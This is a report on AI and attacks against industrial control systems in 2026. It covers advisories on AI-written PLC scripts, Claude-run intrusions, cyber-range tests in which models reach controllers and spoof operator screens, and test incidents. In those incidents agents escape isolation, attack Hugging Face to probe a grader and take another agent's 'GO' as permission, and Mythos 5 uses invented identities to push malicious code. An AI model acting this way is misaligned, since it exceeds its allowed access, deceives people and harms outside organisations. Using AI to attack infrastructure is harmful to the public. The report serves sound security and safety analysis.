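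Nuclear staff could also mistake an attack for a fault, as people did in Saudi Arabia and Poland. At Browns Ferry, nobody ever established where the excess traffic came from. Restoring equipment quickly can destroy the evidence, and staff who believe their plant is isolated may be slower to suspect an intruder.

Of everything in this record, the physical effects tell us least about nuclear plants. Grid workers can close a breaker by hand, and a heating plant can restart its turbine the same morning. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and needs cooling, so a loss of control could have much worse consequences. But reactors also have separate equipment to shut them down and cool them, and none of these attackers had to defeat anything comparable to cause the damage they did.

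## What have attackers done with AI against industrial systems so far?

The attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia spent months preparing to operate or reprogram industrial equipment. In August 2026, US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to shorten this kind of work. The agencies described preparations for attacks but no damage, and they did not name the attackers.

### The August advisory on Siemens controllers

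On 19 August 2026 five US agencies published advisory AA26-231A. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) concerns programmable logic controllers (PLCs) made by the German company Siemens. (The NSA is the National Security Agency, DOE the Department of Energy and EPA the Environmental Protection Agency.)

The attackers start by using services that scan the internet for connected devices to find exposed controllers that run outdated software or have poor protection. They then use AI to write short programs, called scripts, from public information about the controllers and their known flaws. The scripts build on free software for communicating with such equipment, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. A working script can read and change a controller's memory, settings and stored program.

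The agencies listed the most targeted sectors as critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The list doesn't include nuclear reactors, which the US government counts as a separate sector. Attackers may still have had some interest in nuclear sites, since the list covers only the most targeted sectors.

The agencies said AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to develop working attack tools for industrial control systems. To alter a controller, an attacker has to know how it receives messages, how its memory is organised and which flaws its software has. A model can explain this, write the code and correct the code after a failed attempt. The agencies added that AI helps attackers adapt when defenders respond.

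Brian Proctor, who runs the security company Frenos, made a similar point in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026). He said that a lack of expertise used to hold attackers back, but now they only need time, and they need less of it than before. Frenos sells tests of industrial systems, so Proctor has a commercial interest in the warning, but his view matches the agencies'.

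Nobody has published figures for how much AI helped the attackers. The agencies did not compare the scripts with what the same attackers could have written unaided. Part of the method did not need AI, since a competent programmer could already use the scanning services, the public lists of flaws and the free software. AI probably made the most difference to attackers who lacked that skill.

The agencies described people using AI to write tools that exploit weaknesses the equipment's owners could already have fixed. They did not claim that AI had discovered new flaws or run an attack by itself. They also did not name a model or explain how they knew that AI had generated the scripts.

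The agencies also did not report any physical damage. They called the activity an "active threat", but judged that it was "likely" reconnaissance, meant to develop the attackers' abilities and prepare for later disruption. News coverage often sounded more dramatic. For example, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes mainly reconnaissance and testing, despite its headline about active attacks.

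It is unclear whether the attackers have changed anything on a victim's controller. In one passage, the agencies wrote that the attackers were reading and writing data, possibly to test their tools. In another, the agencies wrote that the attackers were reading data to prepare for later changes. Both could be true if the changes so far were small tests.

Even read access can help a saboteur. In CyberScoop's *AI-fueled attacks pose ‘active threat’ to water, other sectors, U.S. agencies warn*, Proctor says that an attacker who has mapped a controller's data knows what normal operation looks like, and therefore what an operator would fail to notice. The early version of Stuxnet used the same idea when it replayed normal readings to the control room. Proctor also told Greig that once the reconnaissance is done, the disruptive half of an operation takes little effort. This is plausible for a pumping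 station that depends on a single controller, but less so for a process with several independent protections, because the attacker would have to defeat each of them.

Michael Garcia, a former senior CISA official, said this was the first CISA advisory he had seen that reported attackers using AI scripts against operational technology, according to CyberScoop. He also noticed that the recommended defences, which include taking controllers off the internet, were conventional.

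Some owners may not know they need to act. The agencies warned that suppliers and contractors may have remote access to controllers without the owner realising that this exposes them. A decade earlier, people interviewed by Baylon and colleagues described the same kind of forgotten connection at nuclear sites.

### The Iranian-linked campaigns

The advisory appeared while the United States was at war with Iran, shortly after other attacks on industrial equipment that officials or journalists had linked to Iran. The public evidence is uneven for each part of the claim that these events together show Iran using AI to attack water and power.

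| Campaign | Use of AI | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-exposed US controllers, advisory of April 2026 | Not established | US agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Not established, but easy to assume because of the August advisory | The US government blamed Iran, while some reporters wrote "suspected" or "allegedly" |
| Small British power plant, July 2026 | Not established | Press reports blamed Iran-linked hackers, but the British government has blamed nobody |
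| Siemens controllers, advisory of August 2026 | Reported by five US agencies | None |

In April, US agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies broadened the warning in July. Greig reported that the hackers were by then targeting equipment from several manufacturers, including Siemens, Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation.

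Also in July, attackers targeted more than 100 US water systems. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some ran equipment by hand. Greig gave a lower figure, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states, but he counted only those that had reported intrusions by early August. His count would exclude utilities that kept the attackers out or had not yet noticed them.

Utilities often issue boil-water notices as a precaution, for example when they lose pressure in the pipes and can't be sure the water is safe. The notices are evidence of disruption, but do not show that anyone drank contaminated water.

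CyberScoop wrote that the US government had blamed Iran for the water attacks. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) more cautiously described Iranian-linked groups as suspects. Federal and state authorities were still investigating when the article appeared on 20 August. Iran is the leading suspect, but others can't check a government accusation the way they could check published evidence.

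The case for AI use in the water attacks is weaker. The August advisory lists water among the most targeted sectors, and the July warning about Iranian-affiliated hackers covered Siemens equipment. Greig thought the advisory appeared to extend the campaign beyond water facilities. This makes it reasonable to suspect that the same people were involved, but many industries use Siemens controllers, so two unrelated groups could easily choose the same equipment. The agencies named Iran in the earlier warnings but not in August, which may mean they were less sure who was responsible.

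In the British case, a cyber attack shut down a small power plant for four days in July. The Telegraph first reported the story and blamed hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime, according to *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026). Its reporters wrote that this was thought to be the first time hackers linked to Tehran had closed such a facility in Britain.

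The government confirmed that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but declined to identify the plant. It said the wider energy system was never at risk. The Financial Times called the plant a "peaker", which is one that runs when demand is high. Britain has dozens of these, and many burn gas and run for only a few hours a week. Four days is longer than the Ukrainian blackouts lasted, but the operator of such a plant may have had little reason to hurry.

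In an extract from The Times in nuclear-news' *Iranian cyberattack on power plant was a ‘warning shot’* (2026), unnamed officials described the attack as a message from Iran about its ability to hit British infrastructure. Nobody reported a power cut. A government source said the plant was far too small for its owner to be legally required to report cyber activity. Attacks on other small generators could therefore have stayed out of public view.

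The plant was not nuclear, and the government's statement about it did not mention AI. Officials have not published the attackers' route, so it is not publicly known whether they crossed from an office network or went straight to an exposed controller.

### AI-run intrusions into office networks

AI has played a much larger part in some attacks on ordinary computer networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of an espionage campaign. It had detected them in mid-September and said with "high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

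People chose the targets. They told Claude it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests, and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then explored the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected logins and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in.

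Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It sometimes reported logins that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. While a wrong password on an office network usually causes only a failed login, a wrong command on a plant network can stop the process and alert the staff, as the bugs in Triton did.

Chemical manufacturers have industrial equipment, but Anthropic described theft of information and did not report any attempt to operate machinery. Its account depends on its own records of how the hackers used Claude. Outside researchers criticised the company for leaving out technical details that other organisations would need to look for the same intruders.

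Criminals have used AI in a similar way. In August 2025, Anthropic described one who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it unless they paid. The AI agent let one person do work that might otherwise have needed a team. Models have improved considerably since both reports, so the errors they made in 2025 are a poor guide to what an attacker could do now.

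In these cases the AI model ran outside the victim's network, but malware can also query a model from a computer it has infected. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent a request to an AI model over the internet and ran the commands it received. The team linked the malware to a Russian group known as APT28. On an isolated plant network, the request would not reach the model.

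An AI agent that steals logins from an office network has repeated the first step of the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Like those attackers, it could then use the logins to enter any plant network that accepts them.

### What British officials expect by 2028

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its annual review on 3 November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware. The NCSC was more definite in the headline of its press release, *Cyber chief*, where it said Britain would face AI-powered attacks on its infrastructure within two years.

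British intelligence assessments use such phrases on a fixed scale, where "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The forecast is therefore strong, but it is easy to fulfil because Britain's critical national infrastructure includes hospitals, banks, food supply and government as well as power stations. A single ransomware attack on a hospital's office computers could make it come true without affecting industrial equipment.

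An earlier forecast has more bearing on physical plants. In a speech reported in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence institute RUSI, the NCSC's chief executive said attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. "Likely" means roughly 55 to 75% on the same scale. The later "highly likely" forecast would come true with a single attack, whereas this one requires many, so the stronger wording does not show that the NCSC has become more confident.

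The August advisory gives some support to the earlier forecast. The attackers it describes used AI against known flaws in industrial controllers, including older models, and looked for targets in several sectors. They had not yet been shown to cause disruption, and the advisory concerns American equipment.

The NCSC also expects hostile states, including China and Russia, to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. It judged China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and thought it "highly likely" that China intends to do so. This assessment does not include a probability that an attack would succeed.

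In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, the NCSC considered AI unlikely to change attackers' basic goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. Its incident figures support this for now. Between September 2025 and August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Most successful attacks still used familiar methods. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, misuse of a valid account, or a remote-access service.

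AI can speed up all four, but each of them depends on a connection or an account that the attacker can use.

Companies may also create new openings for attackers by installing AI. In an earlier assessment, covering the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it almost certain that the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure gives attackers more to exploit. A new two-way link for an AI tool could increase the risk to a nuclear plant more than better malware would.

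Outsiders can check these forecasts only in part, because the NCSC's assessments, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* on threats to 2028, combine public material with classified intelligence. The agency also wants organisations to spend more on security, which gives it a reason to emphasise the danger. Its concern has not eased since the review. In December 2026, its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* argued that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

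The British government's National Risk Register 2026, a public list of emergencies it prepares for, includes a cyber attack on the civil nuclear sector. The register uses reasonable worst cases, which are severe but plausible versions of an emergency, to help planners decide what to prepare for. The entry is not a prediction that such an attack will happen.

### What attacks on exposed controllers leave out

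Anyone on the internet could reach most of the controllers in the April and August warnings, so the attackers, unlike those in Ukraine, did not have to get in through an office network first. A script that works on an exposed controller shows that AI can help with the final step, but it is very little evidence about the earlier steps.

The same script could reach a controller behind a nuclear plant's one-way gateway only if someone carried it in or the staff had overlooked a connection.

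The attackers' preparation could still be useful against an isolated site. Stuxnet also attacked Siemens controllers, and attackers who practise on exposed equipment could develop code for the same models in an isolated plant. AI would speed up that development, but the attackers would still have to learn how the particular plant works.

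## How well do AI models attack industrial systems in tests?

Testers can tell which steps of an attack a model carried out because they choose what it starts with and record what it does, whereas outsiders can rarely separate a model's steps from a person's after a real attack. Several groups ran such tests on real or simulated industrial equipment in 2026, though none targeted a nuclear plant. Scores rose quickly over the year.

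### Cooling Tower

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. AISI does not present the range as a copy of a reactor site, and many non-nuclear power stations and factories also have cooling towers.

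Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could not complete Cooling Tower when AISI tested it that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office technology parts of the range, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. In May a newer version of the same model became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

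AISI's other range at the time, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The April version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10.

The results show that a model can complete an attack on a simulated industrial system by itself. But ten attempts are too few to show that Cooling Tower is harder than the corporate range, or that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%.

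Even a 30% success rate would give an attacker an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Researchers can reset a test range after each failure, but a failed attempt at a working plant may alert the staff.

The ranges were also easier than a real target. The model started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in from the internet. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

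The scores understate what a model could do with more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A run of that size cost roughly $85 with two earlier Claude models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Even a small criminal group could afford many more tokens than that.

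### A hardened office network

AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. On 1 December 2026, it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range.

Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant an attack route, so the models had to find unintended ones. This is much closer to what an attacker faces in a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

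Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates an enterprise network, so the result doesn't measure attacks on industrial equipment. It still has some bearing on them, because office technology stopped Mythos Preview in Cooling Tower in April, and the attackers in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia had to get through office technology before they reached any machinery. By December, the best models could get through hardened office technology.

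AISI tested the two models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A member of the public who asked the models to attack a network would face those safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities but don't show how much of them the public could use.

Safeguards offer less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautioned against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances that open-weight developers might not match as quickly.

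### Booz Allen's model factory

In October 2026 Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, reported the most realistic of the industrial tests. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, has a mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, a motor drive, sensors, a robotic arm and the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The network is divided into layered zones, as in a working factory. The laboratory was isolated from outside networks, a sensible precaution since AI agents have left their test environments before.

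Frontier AI models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set for attacking industrial systems, according to *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026). They mapped the network, found weaknesses in the equipment, wrote working attack code and reached the systems that run production. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The rules required a person to approve any physical action first.

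Booz Allen told the models where the network was divided, but gave them no engineering documents, code or guidance on industrial equipment. This makes the test harder than one in which the model receives a description of its target.

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that a model got from a compromise at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Comparing this with the months that attackers took in Ukraine and Saudi Arabia exaggerates the difference, because the 16 minutes come from a single run and exclude the time needed to compromise the network's edge. Real attackers may also move slowly on purpose, to avoid notice or to learn how a process works before they interfere with it.

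The speed still matters for defence, because an intruder that needs 15 minutes could finish before anyone looks at the first warning.

Unlike AISI's early ranges, the factory had some protection. Firewalls, segmentation and security software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often changed their method or found another route. Two other obstacles were in the machinery itself. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a motor setting blocked a remote start during one run.

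The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's normal functions. An experienced engineer could have done the same, but according to Pogorelec, the models were faster because one run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Changing the default passwords would have made the models' task harder, but the test did not measure by how much.

One model also took over the operators' screens. It recognised that it could send real commands to the controllers while making "the operator screens lie", the same deception that the early version of Stuxnet used at Natanz.

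Moving a robotic arm proves that the model had control, but doing so required no knowledge of a complicated process. To damage a turbine or interfere with reactor cooling, an attacker would have to understand how the equipment responds and which protections would activate.

### What a successful plan is worth

Frenos, the security company whose head had commented on the August advisory, published a much larger set of tests on 21 October. The company gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to reach particular goals. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at complete attack plans.

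| Models | Share of attempts that produced a complete plan |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

These figures come from *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). The results are hard to interpret because Frenos did not name the models. Three frontier models did worse than an open-weight one, which is odd. They may have refused some requests because of their safeguards, or they may have been worse at the task, but nobody can check without knowing which models they were. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas said the researchers had used a fairly simple set-up and that better supporting software could have raised the scores.

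The test measured planning, although Sabin's headline is about hacking. A complete plan can still fail because a password has changed, a link on the network diagram no longer exists, or a machine runs a different version of its software. If a plan had ten steps and each worked 90% of the time, all ten would work in only about 35% of attempts. An agent that can see what went wrong and try something else would do better, but every extra attempt gives staff another chance to notice.

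An attacker used Claude against the municipal water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, among other targets. According to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), the attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified the utility's industrial gateway as a valuable target. The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway. Claude tried passwords, but none worked because the utility had chosen strong ones. Dragos, which examined the intrusion, found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

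Tests on ordinary networks gave similar results. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes an automated method that its developers used to build 1,148 cyber ranges from 287 different attack chains. They found that AI agents made an early break-in substantially more often than they carried the attack on through several computers in a row.

Planning ability matters most when there is an air gap, because the attacker gets no results back. In that respect, the Frenos test is closer than the others to an attack on an isolated plant. But Frenos supplied the information about the target. A real attacker would have to steal that information and couldn't check whether it was still correct.

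A low planning score is not very reassuring either, because a model that cannot write a complete plan from a description might still reach the goal step by step on a live network, where it can correct its mistakes.

### Adapting an attack to another controller

The security company Forescout tested a narrower skill by using Claude to adapt a known exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) to a different industrial controller. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars, and ended with a disabled device.

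*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reported that the findings concerned PLCs in water utilities and other industries. *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* (Fadilpašić, 2026) was calmer, calling the situation "not disastrous just yet".

The test gives a rough idea of what it takes to do the kind of work that US agencies described in their August advisory. If someone can move an attack from one controller to another in an afternoon, using a less common model protects a plant only until someone decides to do that work.

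Disabling a controller is much easier than using it for a chosen purpose, because the attacker doesn't need to understand what the controller runs. Disabling controllers would have been enough to force a shutdown at Browns Ferry, where unresponsive controllers stopped both recirculation pumps. An attacker could not cause slow, hidden damage like Stuxnet's just by disabling controllers.

Forescout's broader benchmark gives an idea of how fast models have improved at such work. In 2025 it tested 50 models, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026 half of the models it tested produced a simple one without human help, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*

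### CritBench and the value of specialised tools

The most detailed published results come from *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a university study that tested five models on 81 tasks involving digital substations. A substation connects power lines and changes their voltage. In a digital substation, the measuring devices, relays and circuit breakers exchange messages over a network.

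In 30 of the tasks, the model had to find information in configuration files, for example by counting the devices of a certain type. Another 30 used recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21, the model was connected to a running simulation of a substation device and had to explore it or change something, for example by opening a circuit breaker. For these tasks, the researchers checked the device's internal state where they could instead of relying on the model's report of success.

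The researchers ran the models with ordinary command-line tools and then with tools made for substation equipment, which handled the message formats for the models.

| Type of task | GPT-5.1, ordinary tools | GPT-5.1, specialised tools | Average of five models, ordinary tools | Average of five models, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 96% | 95% | 78% | 93% |
| Recorded traffic | 85% | 93% | 70% | 77% |
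| Live device | 60% | 98% | 41% | 79% |

Keppler and colleagues conclude that models know the terminology and read files well but become unreliable when they have to change a live system. That is a fair summary of how the models performed with ordinary tools. They often tried to write to read-only values, and some got stuck in loops when a device returned an unfamiliar answer or none.

The conclusion looks too reassuring, at least for the best model when it has the specialised tools. With them, GPT-5.1's score on live tasks rose from 60% to 98%. The paper reports low success on the most serious tasks, such as disabling a protective function or falsifying a measurement, but a model that scores 98% can have failed few tasks of any kind. Most of the failures on serious tasks presumably came from the weaker models or from runs without the tools.

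Much of the apparent weakness was therefore in the software around the model, and an attacker can write or download better software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* makes a similar point about a different Booz Allen test, on a defended office network. Booz Allen deliberately gave the models no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos reached the end. As the article's title indicates, the ranking no longer held once a cheap program was added.

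CritBench was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The substation device was simulated in software, without the quirks of a manufacturer's real product, and the model was given the device's network address at the start. The models tested, including GPT-5.1, were also old by December 2026, when AISI ran its tests with GPT-6.2 Astra, several releases later.

### What the tests have in common

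| Test | Starting access | Realism | Defenders | Physical equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Already on the network | Simulated network with built-in weaknesses | None | None | Failed in April, 3 of 10 attempts in May |
| Booz Allen | The network's edge, with its divisions known | Imitation factory with hundreds of devices | Firewalls, segmentation and security software | Controllers, motor drive, sensors, robotic arm | All eight objectives met |
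| Frenos | Information about the target | Planning only | None to get past | None | About 90% for three models, 5% to 36% for others reported |
| Forescout | A known exploit for another controller | One device | None to get past | One controller | Device disabled |
| CritBench | Files, recordings or a direct connection | Software imitation of substation equipment | None | None | 60% of live tasks for the best model, 98% with specialised tools |

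Three of the five testers sell security products or services. Booz Allen's customers include the US military, and its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises the Chantilly laboratory where the test took place. Frenos sells tests of industrial systems, and Forescout sells products that protect networks. All three benefit if readers are worried, and they choose what to test and which results to publish. AISI and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Keppler and colleagues work, don't sell such products or services. Their results also point to rapid improvement, so the commercial interest is a better reason to doubt particular numbers than to doubt the trend.

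None of the tests put a model against a defended plant behind a one-way gateway, the arrangement that the US regulator's guide describes for a reactor's most important systems. The results therefore provide the least evidence about the setup most relevant to nuclear sabotage. In every live test, the model could send a message to the equipment and read the reply. Booz Allen's models could move between zones because traffic could pass in both directions at some point in the network.

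A useful test would place a model on the office side to see whether it could find or create a way around the gateway. This would be more informative than testing the gateway alone, since the gateway's hardware has no inward path. The model might find an unrecorded supplier connection, or a technician who would carry in an altered update. Such a test would need real staff with their ordinary habits and would have to run for weeks.

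No test included several independent protections that all had to fail, as they would have to for an accident at a reactor. None required the model to stay hidden for months while it learned how a process behaves, or to damage a machine in a planned way.

The omissions can also make the models look less dangerous than they are. Laboratory tests count an attack that goes wrong as a failure, but at a real site it could still do harm, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic. An agent could shut down a plant without knowing how to control it. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attempt could disrupt essential operations, as excess traffic did at Browns Ferry.

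Stormbreaker, a US government testbed, could fill some of these gaps. CESER (2026), the Energy Department's office for cyber security and energy security, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test AI in power systems and other industrial settings, and announced it in July 2026. Most benchmarks give different models the same fixed set of problems. Stormbreaker also lets testers keep the same model and change one other thing, such as its instructions, its tools or the network it faces. They can also make a scenario harder in stages until the model fails.

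That second method could show which barrier stops a model. Testers might start with an open network, add a firewall, then stricter zones, then a one-way gateway, and note where the attack ends. The announcement includes no scores. According to it, plant operators can use the testbed to study AI for defence as well as attack. Another US laboratory, PNNL (2026), reported that its AI tool took three hours to help defend a simulated water treatment plant against an attack of more than 100 steps, and that reconstructing such an attack usually takes weeks.

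Testers would need to repeat any test often. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved within about a month. A finding that a model cannot get past a firewall may hold only until the next release, but a finding that depends on there being no inward connection would also hold for later models, as long as none is added.

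## Could an AI system attack a plant without being told to?

In all of these tests, people told the models what to attack. An AI agent could also attack a plant without being told to, in two ways. In an instrumental attack, the agent breaks into another system to complete a task someone gave it. In a self-directed attack, the agent acts on a harmful aim that nobody gave it.

Instructed attacks are well documented. Examples include those by spies and criminals who used Claude in 2025, and the one by the model that completed Cooling Tower. Instrumental attacks on real organisations came to light in July 2026. The investigations that followed found no self-directed attacks.

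### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, where each agent has to use a specified flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some got around both restrictions, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

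OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

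The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, because the specified flaw gave no access to the flag. They had worked out the flags by other means but expected an automated grader to reject flags obtained that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, not to steal answers.

OpenAI (2026) had given a simpler explanation on 21 July, that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test. METR's explanation fits the later evidence better. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the agents already had the correct flag and that its grader never checked how an agent had obtained it. The attack therefore could not have improved those agents' scores.

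Many agents recognised in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. Other agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. An agent that maintains plant equipment could receive the same kind of false permission if it exchanges messages with other agents.

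OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models run with. It later found in an experiment that the normal ChatGPT set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The company still called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, used the same phrase when giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

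METR's findings have limits. Its three-person team spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from the report. The team had far too much material to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in Britain

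Later that month, agents attacked outsiders during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of two cyber ranges with seven models. In 10 of those runs, the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Most of the 19 actions came from one long run, so counting runs gives a better idea of how often the agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35.

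In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. Posing as several invented people, it pressed the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real-world harm.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. The institute had turned off safeguards against hacking and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of 10 runs with such instructions. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where the instructions were correct.

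Willison (2026), a software developer, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had open internet access and no safeguards against hacking. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach outsiders, but they explain the invented identities less well, since nobody had asked the model to deceive anyone.

It is also unclear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the model in simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

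Newer models attacked much less often in follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised they were being tested. If that is the reason, their good behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to how they would behave at a plant.

### Which test environments were isolated?

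The July incidents are easy to describe as a series of escapes, but the testers had made quite different arrangements.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access and believed this itself, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, which ran the test environment, had left the connection open. A fourth case, from January 2026, was found later.

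OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during a test at Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. OpenAI said the models had received internet access by mistake, but an unnamed source told Axios that the access was meant to make the tests realistic and that the companies had not fully agreed on the procedures.

| Test | Internet access the testers intended | How the agents got online |
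|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | None, apart from a controlled connection for installing software | They exploited previously unknown flaws |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | None | The connection was already open by mistake |
| OpenAI's test at Irregular | Disputed | The connection was already open |
| UK AI Security Institute's test | Full access | The institute had given them access |

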